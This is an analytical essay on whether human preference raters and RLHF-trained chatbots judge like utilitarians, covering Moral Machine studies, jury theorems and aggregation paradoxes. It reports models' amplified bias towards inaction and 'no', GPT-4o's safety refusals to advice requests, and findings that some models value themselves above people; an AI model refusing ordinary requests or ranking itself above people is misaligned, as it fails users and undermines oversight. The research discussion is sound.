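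In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.10 and a 53% preference to a gap of 0.12, so the number of victims mattered about nine times as much as whether the car stayed on course or swerved. If the two effects add, a reward model fitted to these choices would score a life-saving swerve about 0.98 above staying on course, which corresponds to 73% of people choosing to swerve. A car trained on such ratings should not have stopped swerving altogether. According to Scientific American, many moral philosophers draw a sharper line between action and inaction than the site's users did.

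The test of numbers was easy, however. According to the supplement to Awad and colleagues' paper, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one plus between one and four more, some of whom could be pets. Anyone minimising deaths would always spare the larger group, but about a quarter of choices spared the smaller one. Other factors probably explain some of these choices; for example, a user might have spared a smaller group because it was crossing legally. The users were also volunteers, mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, though reweighting the American sample to match the population's age, sex, income and education changed the results little.

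In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine forced people to choose between groups, so nobody could answer that a car should ignore the difference. They asked American and British participants similar questions, and gave about half of them a third option of treating the groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when the third option was available, 97.9% chose to treat the sexes equally. Equal treatment became the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few.

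Changing the method therefore removed most of the other preferences, but not the preference for saving more people. In a reply, the Moral Machine team reported on 585,531 users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning indifference. These users again strongly preferred saving more lives, but their most common answer on avoiding intervention was the midpoint.

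Driving simulators give similar results. In Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues' *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (2019), participants drove a virtual car towards two blocked lanes and had to choose one. The people in the lanes varied in age and number, and some stood on a pavement. Participants generally spared as many people as possible, and the other factors had limited influence. They were acting rather than judging, and nobody had to push anyone or use a body to stop a vehicle. In that respect, their situation was closer to the driving experiment than the footbridge case is.

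The claim that raters in general reject minimising casualties is therefore wrong, at least for collisions. There is good evidence, though, that many people resist minimising casualties when it means using someone as a tool or physically attacking them, and when they or their families would be the ones harmed. Mbrice and colleagues' two raters may have been unusual, or the scenarios may have contained features that the Moral Machine left out. Either explanation is more plausible than a general human preference for letting more people die.

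### Why one rater can be utilitarian in only one way

Trolley problems and collisions test whether people will accept harm to a few to save many, but not whether they care about strangers as much as about themselves. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two separately. People rate its nine statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

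Four statements are about instrumental harm. One is that it is right to harm an innocent person when that is a necessary means of helping several others. The other five are about impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's good. One of these is that a person must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency. A consistent utilitarian would agree with both examples.

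Among ordinary people the two scores are only weakly related. People who score high on impartial beneficence tend to have more empathy and to identify with humanity as a whole, while those who score high on instrumental harm tend to have less empathy and more of the traits psychologists associate with psychopathy. For example, someone might push the man off the footbridge because violence doesn't trouble them much, but never think of giving money to strangers abroad. Someone who would donate a kidney to a stranger might still refuse to push.

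A developer who chose raters for their utilitarian answers to trolley problems could end up with a group of the first kind. In the earlier example of the town that can fund only one project, these raters might well vote for their own park path over treatment for ten sick strangers. Raters of the second kind would probably choose the treatment but reject the utilitarian answer in Transplant. Preference labels about collisions give almost no information about impartial beneficence, so a rater could choose the option with the fewest casualties every time without accepting the whole theory.

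### Do people add benefits up?

An alternative to adding up everyone's benefits is to multiply them, which favours policies that leave nobody with very little. Economists call this the Nash product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule matches people's judgements, using choices between health policies that affect three groups of equal size. In one scenario the policies cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

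| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours policy two and the product favours policy three. In scenarios like this, where the rules disagreed, 54% of responses matched the product, 17% matched the sum and 29% matched neither. When participants also saw a bar chart, in which the policy with the highest sum covered the largest area, 76% of responses matched the product and 12% matched the sum.

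Responses were noisy when people saw no chart. In control scenarios where both rules led to the same policy, only 42% of responses chose it, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, compared with 73% when people saw the bar chart. The preference for the product is much clearer among people who seem to have understood the numbers, although the chart may also have made people focus on the group that would get almost nothing.

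This is less clearly a departure from utilitarianism than Moore and colleagues suggest. The numbers in the scenarios are dollars, days, minutes and years, but utilitarianism adds up well-being. If the first $51 off a medical bill does a person more good than the next $50, a utilitarian may also prefer policy three. Choosing the largest product is the same as choosing the largest sum of logarithms, and a logarithm is a standard way to describe benefits that shrink as a person gets more. Participants who chose policy three may have been adding up well-being in this way.

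The question also asked for the "best compromise", and a policy that gives one group a dollar is hardly a compromise. More answers might have matched the sum if the question had asked which policy does the most good. In any case, the two rules rarely conflict in choices about collisions. When Moore and colleagues applied both to Moral Machine data, the rules gave different answers in 89 of 12,600 cases.

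### What the wording of the question changes

The same person can give different answers when asked what is right, what they would do and what a machine should do. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people's moral approval of self-driving cars diverged from their willingness to buy them. People may also be poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had some participants choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking one mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as those who faced it.

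People seem to give more utilitarian answers when asked about a machine. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) described a runaway train in a mine that either a person or a robot could divert. Participants expected the robot, more than the person, to sacrifice one miner to save the others, and blamed it more if it didn't. Raters may therefore approve of swerves by a self-driving car that they would condemn in a human driver.

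Small changes in how the options are worded can also change people's answers. Bigman and Gray first asked whether a self-driving car should "kill" one group, "kill" the other, or treat both equally, which made the third option sound harmless. The Moral Machine team pointed out that this option could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill" both. When Bigman and Gray reworded it to mention killing in a later study, the share choosing it fell by at least 16 percentage points for half the questions. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status.

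The format of the answer can also change which considerations people use. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* compared choosing between two treatments, rating them, and matching, in which people give the number that would make two options equally acceptable. Participants relied on the treatments' effectiveness when matching but gave more weight to patients' suffering when choosing or rating, and the same person could reverse their preference from one task to another. Suffering matters to a utilitarian as much as effectiveness does, so neither format is the utilitarian one. But a developer who collected matching judgements instead of choices from the same raters could get a different ranking of the treatments.

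Mbrice and colleagues asked raters which of two trajectories was "more ethically appropriate". One rater could take this to mean which crash does less harm, and another to mean what a decent driver would do.

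## Do language models trained on human feedback judge like utilitarians?

Chatbots are a much bigger test than the driving experiment, because developers have trained them on ratings from large numbers of people. Researchers have since given them many of the standard moral dilemmas, and on the whole the chatbots don't judge like utilitarians. Most will divert a trolley to save five people, but many refuse to push a man off a bridge for the same result, and some tend to choose whichever option involves doing nothing. Their answers can also change with details as small as whether the options are labelled with numbers or letters, which makes some of the published findings unreliable.

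### A stronger pull towards inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with people in four studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 of the dilemmas set cost–benefit reasoning against a moral rule, for example in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, for example in deciding whether to save water in a drought. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier.

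The models were more altruistic than people in the nine group problems. In the 13 moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did. They preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Deontology doesn't explain this pattern, because a deontologist would act when a rule required it.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports the size of the effect for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. If the altruistic option does the most good, a utilitarian would choose it every time, and the models came close to that only when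 it required no action.

The second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and a separate bias towards the word "no". In one dilemma, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. Anyone with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other, but the models often answered no to both. The third study repeated the tests on 491 people with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and both biases appeared again. On those dilemmas, rewording the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception to the bias towards "no".

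Language models also favour "no" on questions that aren't about morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, when English questions offered yes and no instead of neutral A/B options.

### Did raters cause the biases?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. One had only its initial training on text, another was Meta's chatbot version, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Centaur's results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't automatically produce these biases, so the likely cause is something specific to chatbot training.

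That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one family of models, and the differences between them could have other explanations. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer moral questions almost at random, which would show no bias in either direction. Centaur learned from the answers of experimental participants, so it should resemble people more closely than a chatbot does, whatever caused the chatbot's bias.

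Even if chatbot training caused the biases, the raters' judgements may not have. Such training usually combines example answers, preference labels and safety training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The developer also writes the guidelines that raters follow. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the paper, told Dolan that the biases came from training on "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". This experiment can't separate the company's influence from that of its users.

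Raters could have caused the "no" bias indirectly by preferring cautious advice. It probably didn't come from their own moral views, since people who answered the same dilemmas barely showed it. A rater who would leave a call to help a roommate might still mark down a chatbot that tells a stranger to do so. That rating would reflect a view of how chatbots should behave, and a reward model fitted to it would learn little about which act is right.

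An experiment could separate these causes by training three copies of one pretrained model. The first would learn only from example answers. The second and third would also learn from raters' labels, with no guidelines for the second copy's raters and the developer's guidelines for the third's. If omission bias appeared in the second copy but not the first, the raters would be the likely source. Checking the labels directly for a preference for inaction would take less work.

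### Are newer models more utilitarian?

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported the opposite of Cheung and colleagues' result. They asked two OpenAI models from 2024 about the switch and footbridge cases, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o said to pull the lever 41.5% of the time and never said to push the man. The other model, o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, said to pull the lever 99.2% of the time and to push the man 40.1%. They saw a shift towards utilitarianism as models became better at reasoning.

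Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in March 2026 with different wordings. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?" and named the dilemma without describing it. In one variation, he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. In another, he described the situation in full. The table shows how often four models gave the utilitarian answer.

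| Model | Switch: "Should I?" | Switch: "permissible?" | Footbridge: full description | Footbridge: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100% | 100% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (2025) | 86% | 97% | 43% | 9% |

In the switch case, the prompt caused most of the apparent shift between versions. GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time when a user asked for advice, but it was as utilitarian as the reasoning models when asked about permissibility. Himmelreich describes these as safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score deserves little weight, because the model still answered "yes" when the prompt swapped the meanings of yes and no.

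In the footbridge case, reasoning models usually gave more utilitarian answers than other models, though o3's rate of such answers fell from 43% to 9% when the wording changed. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" in the switch case dropped from 30% to 14% in nine days, even though Himmelreich used the same prompt and the same version of the model.

Awad and colleagues' international survey found that 81% of people would sacrifice one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. GPT-4o is more utilitarian than these respondents in the first case and much less so in the second. The percentages aren't quite comparable, however, because the survey's measure how a population divides, while the model's measure how consistently one system gives the same answer.

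Ordinary raters could have produced the near-unanimity in the switch case. If 81% of raters approve of diverting the trolley, the Bradley-Terry score gap is 1.45. Under the training objective described earlier, a policy that starts at even odds reaches odds of exp(β × 1.45) in favour. When β is 3, the odds are about 77 to 1, so the policy diverts the trolley almost 99% of the time. The same calculation for the footbridge case, where raters are nearly evenly split, gives 53%. GPT-4o's 0% therefore needs another explanation. Its raters may have been much more opposed to pushing than Awad and colleagues' respondents were, or OpenAI may have trained it not to endorse violence.

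Other comparisons don't show a general utilitarian tendency. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used 60 scenarios and found that two old GPT-3.5 models were no more utilitarian than people. One was less utilitarian than people in dilemmas that involve harming someone directly. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet and found that both switched between utilitarian and deontological answers depending on the case.

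### When the labels decide the answer

Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models scenarios like those on the Moral Machine website and concluded that most of them shared people's main preferences, including for saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined his study in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found that a model can look as though it has moral views when it always picks the first option.

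Each scenario offered a "Case 1" and a "Case 2". Oh and Demberg repeated the test with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" while keeping the people and outcomes the same. With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

Takemoto's program had distributed the options unevenly, so a model could seem to prefer one group without reading the scenarios. Where group size was the issue, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have spared the larger group 75% of the time. By coincidence, people on the Moral Machine website spared the larger group about as often.

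Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tried 16 versions of the prompt, with changes such as a different separator or a question mark. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from 2024, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of scenarios, and the smaller models were far less consistent.

Oh and Demberg also looked at scenarios in which the groups differed in only one respect, and counted how often a change to the prompt altered the larger model's answer. The rate was 70% when the groups differed by sex, but 22% when they differed in number and 16% when the choice was between people and pets. So the preference for saving more lives was among the most stable, as it was among people when researchers changed the question. Even so, swapping the labels alone changed 73% of the answers about numbers. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in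 dilemmas. It seems safer to conclude only that a single forced choice is weak evidence of what a model favours.

### Tests that vary the question

One remedy is to ask about the same two outcomes twice, swapping which one requires action. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Anyone who thinks one outcome is better should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

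Eight models answered no to both questions in 6% to 55% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within each of three model families, the larger model gave this pair of answers less often. The rate fell from 49% to 11% for Llama 3.1 and from 27% to 17% for Qwen3.5, the newest family tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but its answers were still inconsistent, because it answered yes to both questions in 23% of scenarios. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios where prompts based on different moral theories gave conflicting answers, which made omission bias more likely. The average rate was about 30% in these scenarios and 12% in those they rejected.

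A model that simply favoured the word "no" would also answer "no" both times. The test therefore can't separate omission bias from the yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several of these effects in ten models, including 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang used 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues, and collected 1.35 million answers, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were yes and no or neutral labels.

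With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the cost–benefit option when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Huang traced 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to its position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same comparison, but with neutral labels it leaned strongly towards affirming whatever the question proposed, so it was more likely to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. Extended reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others.

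Huang also found that the models' underlying judgements were stable. He had the models rate each option on numerical scales worded in many different ways, and separately had them state a decision in their own words. Other models then classified the written decisions. The models chose one option in 97.5% of their written answers, and these decisions agreed closely with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). The older models that Oh and Demberg tested may have lacked such stable judgements.

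The ratings are the best evidence on whether recent chatbots judge like utilitarians. Every model's ratings ranged from strong support for the cost–benefit option in some dilemmas to strong support for the moral rule in others. A utilitarian would favour the rule only where breaking it did less good overall, but in most of these dilemmas breaking it would do more. The models also broadly agreed about which dilemmas justified breaking a rule. They seem to judge case by case, as most people do.

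### Reasons and choices

A model can choose the act that utilitarianism recommends for a reason that utilitarians would reject. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) therefore examined models' reasons as well as their choices in 640 self-driving car dilemmas. They classed 16 kinds of reason as either consequentialist (concerned with results), such as saving the most lives, or deontological, such as obeying the law. Another language model then sorted the answers by kind of reason.

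Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before choosing, and mostly consequentialist reasons when they chose first and explained afterwards. A chatbot asked to justify its verdict may therefore give an explanation that sounds more utilitarian than the reasoning it would have given beforehand.

The models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when the groups were the same size. This contrast was sharper in more capable models. However, a model that saves the larger group and otherwise refuses to discriminate could be following utilitarianism in both cases. The classification counts treating people equally as deontological, but utilitarians also count everyone's well-being equally, and they have no reason to prefer either of two groups that are the same size and stand to lose the same amount.

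### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

A finished chatbot reflects all of its training, so its answers are only indirect evidence about raters. The reward model gives more direct evidence because it is trained on raters' judgements. Researchers can give it several answers to a contested question, see which scores highest, and compare the result with the opinions of different groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) did this and found that reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly. Some also gave high scores to harmful stereotypes. Adding instructions to favour a particular group's views did not fix the problem.

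These results count against the idea that a reward model gives everyone's opinion equal weight. Even a reward model that did so wouldn't be utilitarian because, as in the town example, it would combine people's opinions rather than their well-being.

### Coherent preferences are not utilitarian preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) argues that large language models have coherent utility functions, and that the coherence increases as models become more capable. "Coherent" here means that a model's preferences are consistent, not that they are utilitarian. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for a set of numbers, one for each outcome, that would predict the choices, much as a reward model is fitted to raters' comparisons. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can predict all three choices. The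 numbers fitted the choices of more capable models better.

A utility function in this sense can represent almost any set of values. Suppose a system counts each life in one country as worth ten lives elsewhere. It will save two people in that country (20 units) over fifteen elsewhere (15 units), whereas a utilitarian would save the fifteen. The system can apply its rule without contradicting itself, and can handle risk correctly by weighing each outcome by its probability. Mazeika and colleagues report models that valued lives differently by country, and some that valued themselves above people. Such preferences can be coherent, but they conflict with the utilitarian principle of counting each person's well-being equally.

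Even a refusal to push someone off a bridge can be coherent. A system's utility function could assign −1 to each death and an additional −100 to pushing a person to their death. In the switch case, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so the system diverts it. In the footbridge case, pushing scores −101 and doing nothing scores −5, so it refuses to push. This single function produces both of the answers GPT-4o gave when Himmelreich described the two cases in full. The function is not utilitarian, because the −100 attaches to the act of pushing and not to anyone's well-being.

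## Would more raters bring the verdicts closer to the theory?

Mbrice and colleagues had only two raters and thought a larger group might do better. Pooling many raters' judgements should bring the result closer to the theory's verdict if the raters err in different directions. If they err in the same direction, like thermometers that all read two degrees high, adding more raters won't correct the error and will make the wrong verdict look more certain.

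### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet set out conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of picking the correct one, and that chance is above 50%. The members' errors are independent, so knowing that one member got a case wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (both of odd size, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

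For n raters the chance is

P(majority right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 25 such raters it is right about 85% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time, which is much worse than asking one person.

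In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind such results is that an objectively correct option exists. Many philosophers would dispute this for moral questions, but the assumption is harmless here because the developer's chosen theory supplies the correct answer.

The theorem is about votes, but it also applies to reward models. For any one pair of options, a Bradley-Terry model gives the higher score to whichever option most raters chose. Adding raters makes it more likely that the wider population also favours that option. The gap between the two scores depends on the share of people who favour each option, not on how many people the developer asks.

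### Errors that raters share

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Their analysis of the larger of two studies covers 52 people, who saw this pair among others:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 5 | 10 |
| Elderly dependents | 0 | 2 |
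| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 30 |
| Years already waited | 7 | 3 |
| Weight | Normal | Obese |

People chose patient A 72% of the time. A utilitarian would probably choose patient B, who would gain twice as many years and has two people to support. Fairness may favour someone who has waited a long time, but the wait doesn't increase the good the kidney will do, and the figure for years gained should already reflect any effect of obesity on survival. If B is the right answer, each rater has a 28% chance of choosing it, and the majority of 25 independent raters would be right about 1% of the time.

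Raters can have a good average record and still usually be wrong on some cases. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 30% of the time on the other half, an average of 60%. The majority of 25 such raters would be right almost always on the first half but only about 2% of the time on the second, so adding raters would lower overall accuracy from 60% to 51%. A developer who knew only the 60% average might expect it to rise to 85%.

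Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. One reason is that raters judging the same case see the same misleading details. Their errors look independent only if we consider one case at a time, but then most raters will be wrong on some cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the idea of infallible huge groups rests on unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

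Even the weaker claim can fail when raters sometimes rely on the same rule of thumb. Suppose the rule is to spare whoever is crossing legally, and that it matches the utilitarian verdict in 60% of cases. On each case every rater has a 30% chance of following the rule, and otherwise judges independently with a 60% chance of being right. Any single rater is still right 60% of the time, but the majority does much worse than it would if the raters were independent:

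| Raters | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Each right 60%, with a shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 62% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60% |

On average, 72% of raters are right when the rule gives the right answer, but only 42% are when it misleads. A very large group therefore gets a case right exactly when the rule does, and 1,001 raters do no better than one. Smaller groups do slightly better because they are sometimes right by chance when the rule is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, by the same two philosophers, mentions rival theorems with similar conclusions, either that a small group is best or that a very large one remains fallible.

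Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent raters whose average vote would be equally precise. If every pair of raters has correlation ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In the example ρ is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Although this correlation is weak, 25 raters are equivalent to only about 8 independent ones, 1,001 are equivalent to about 11, and no number is equivalent to more than 1/0.09, or about 11. Even these figures overstate the raters' accuracy, because the formula measures how much the average vote fluctuates, and a vote that barely fluctuates can still favour the wrong answer. The majority of 11 independent raters would be right 75% of the time, whereas the majority of 1,001 raters with the shared rule is right 60% of the time.

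So recruiting raters who make different mistakes helps more than just recruiting more raters. Such raters may be hard to find for the biases that matter here. In the survey of trolley problems, support for sacrificing one person was highest in the switch case, lower in the loop case and lowest in the footbridge case in all 42 countries, so an international panel would probably show the same pattern.

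Using language models in place of human raters makes the problem worse. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave 14 kidney dilemmas to eight models from 2024 and 2025, 60 times each. People gave a minority answer 17% of the time, but the models did so only 0.2% to 6% of the time. Collecting a thousand labels from one model is therefore closer to asking one person repeatedly than to asking a thousand people.

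### Majorities that fit no theory

A majority can also hold a combination of views that no consistent person could hold. Suppose three raters consider whether a car should swerve. They agree that swerving is right if it kills fewer people and killing fewer is what makes an act right, and not otherwise. They vote on each part and on the conclusion:

| | Swerving kills fewer | Killing fewer makes it right | Swerving is right |
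|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent. Rater 2 rejects the utilitarian principle, while rater 3 accepts it but has misread the situation. Yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A utilitarian who accepted the premises would have to swerve, and a deontologist would reject the second premise, so the majority's view fits neither theory.

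Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure always gives complete and consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all people alike and decides every proposition by the same rule.

More raters don't help here either. If 65% of a population accepts each premise, independently of the other, only about 42% will accept both. A small group might avoid the contradiction by chance, but a group of 1,001 almost certainly won't.

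The contradiction cannot arise if the raters can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other (List, 2002, *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*). The three raters above cannot do this, because each is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Raters who agreed on the facts and differed only in how many lives would justify a swerve could line up in order of that number, but real raters are likely to differ about both facts and principles.

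Preference labels record only the last column, so a developer would see two votes to one against swerving and might conclude that these raters oppose utilitarianism, when two of the three accept its principle. If swerving really would kill fewer people, a vote on the premises would have led to the utilitarian answer.

### A voting system for self-driving cars

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) use data from the Moral Machine website to build a decision rule from many people's moral judgements. They argue that a society can automate ethical decisions without agreeing on principles, by aggregating its members' opinions. They intend the system only for emergencies in which every technical and legal way out has failed. They also cite an earlier suggestion that individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" might cancel out when judgements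 are combined, which applies the jury theorem's reasoning to ethics.

They began with 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, about 14 each. They then fitted a set of weights for each visitor, covering 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of characters, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were doctors, pregnant women or dogs. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the chance that a visitor chooses one outcome over another depends on the gap between their scores, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. They averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. In an emergency, the car would score its options with these average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

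Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a voting rule applied to this average model will accept the highest-scoring option as a winner if the rule treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because people ranked it higher. Almost every sensible rule meets these conditions, so the designer doesn't have to choose between dozens of them, but the averaging has already determined how much each person counts. Suppose two voters lean against swerving, with scores of −1, and a third strongly favours it, with a score of +5. The average is +1, so the car swerves. If each person's fitted model instead had one vote, split according to its probability of choosing each option, swerving would get only 44% of the vote.

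Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same option as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures show that averaging is a good shortcut for polling the fitted models. They don't measure whether those models match the visitors' judgements or whether the visitors were right.

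There is some reason to doubt the match, because 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, 30 answers from each voter led to the correct winner among five options only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers, but expect much of the noise to cancel across so many people. That is reasonable for random noise, but averaging would preserve a preference that most visitors share.

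The result is not utilitarian either. It maximises something called utility, but this measures approval, which is often confused with well-being. The number of victims is one feature among 23, and a strong enough preference about sex or profession could outweigh it. The data also leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, both of which a utilitarian would need. Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's choices "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision need not be an ethical one. It also quotes a later description of the method as ensuring "global utility maximization", which it contrasts with classical utilitarianism.

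*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that researchers gathered the data to describe people's preferences and then proposed using it to automate decisions. Data gathered for one purpose can still suit another. The objection is stronger against using the data as a benchmark, because a car's agreement with the website's visitors doesn't show that its decisions are morally right.

### Weights for kidney patients

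In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. A computer program finds the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used the public's moral judgements to break the ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy ought and ought not to consider. The most popular were age, behaviour affecting health, and general health. The researchers turned these into eight patient profiles: aged 30 or 70, having one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model converted their choices into weights. The healthy young light drinker got a weight of 1.00, the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.24,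 and the older heavy drinker with cancer in remission got 0.003.

If the program had simply added up these weights, it would have given a kidney to one patient of the first kind rather than to four of the second, whose weights sum to 0.94. Nobody asked the 289 raters about such a choice, and probably very few would have endorsed it. Freedman and colleagues saw the problem and used the weights only to break ties between sets with the maximum number of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues still criticise them for treating weights that predict choices as measures of social benefit.

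The criticism mattered little for breaking ties. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated exchange matched almost the same proportion of patients with each profile. The order had a large effect on who was matched. Both the ordinary program and the new one found matches for about 62% of patients over five simulated years, but under the new one patients with the top profile were nearly twice as likely to get a match as those with the bottom one. Nearly all the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types.

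This is a better way to use raters than the voting system, at least for a utilitarian. The program maximises the number of transplants, a rough proxy for total benefit, and uses raters' opinions only to break ties. Those opinions can still lead to the wrong choice, because a utilitarian would break ties by expected benefit, and some raters may have marked heavy drinkers down to punish them. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights on real patients.

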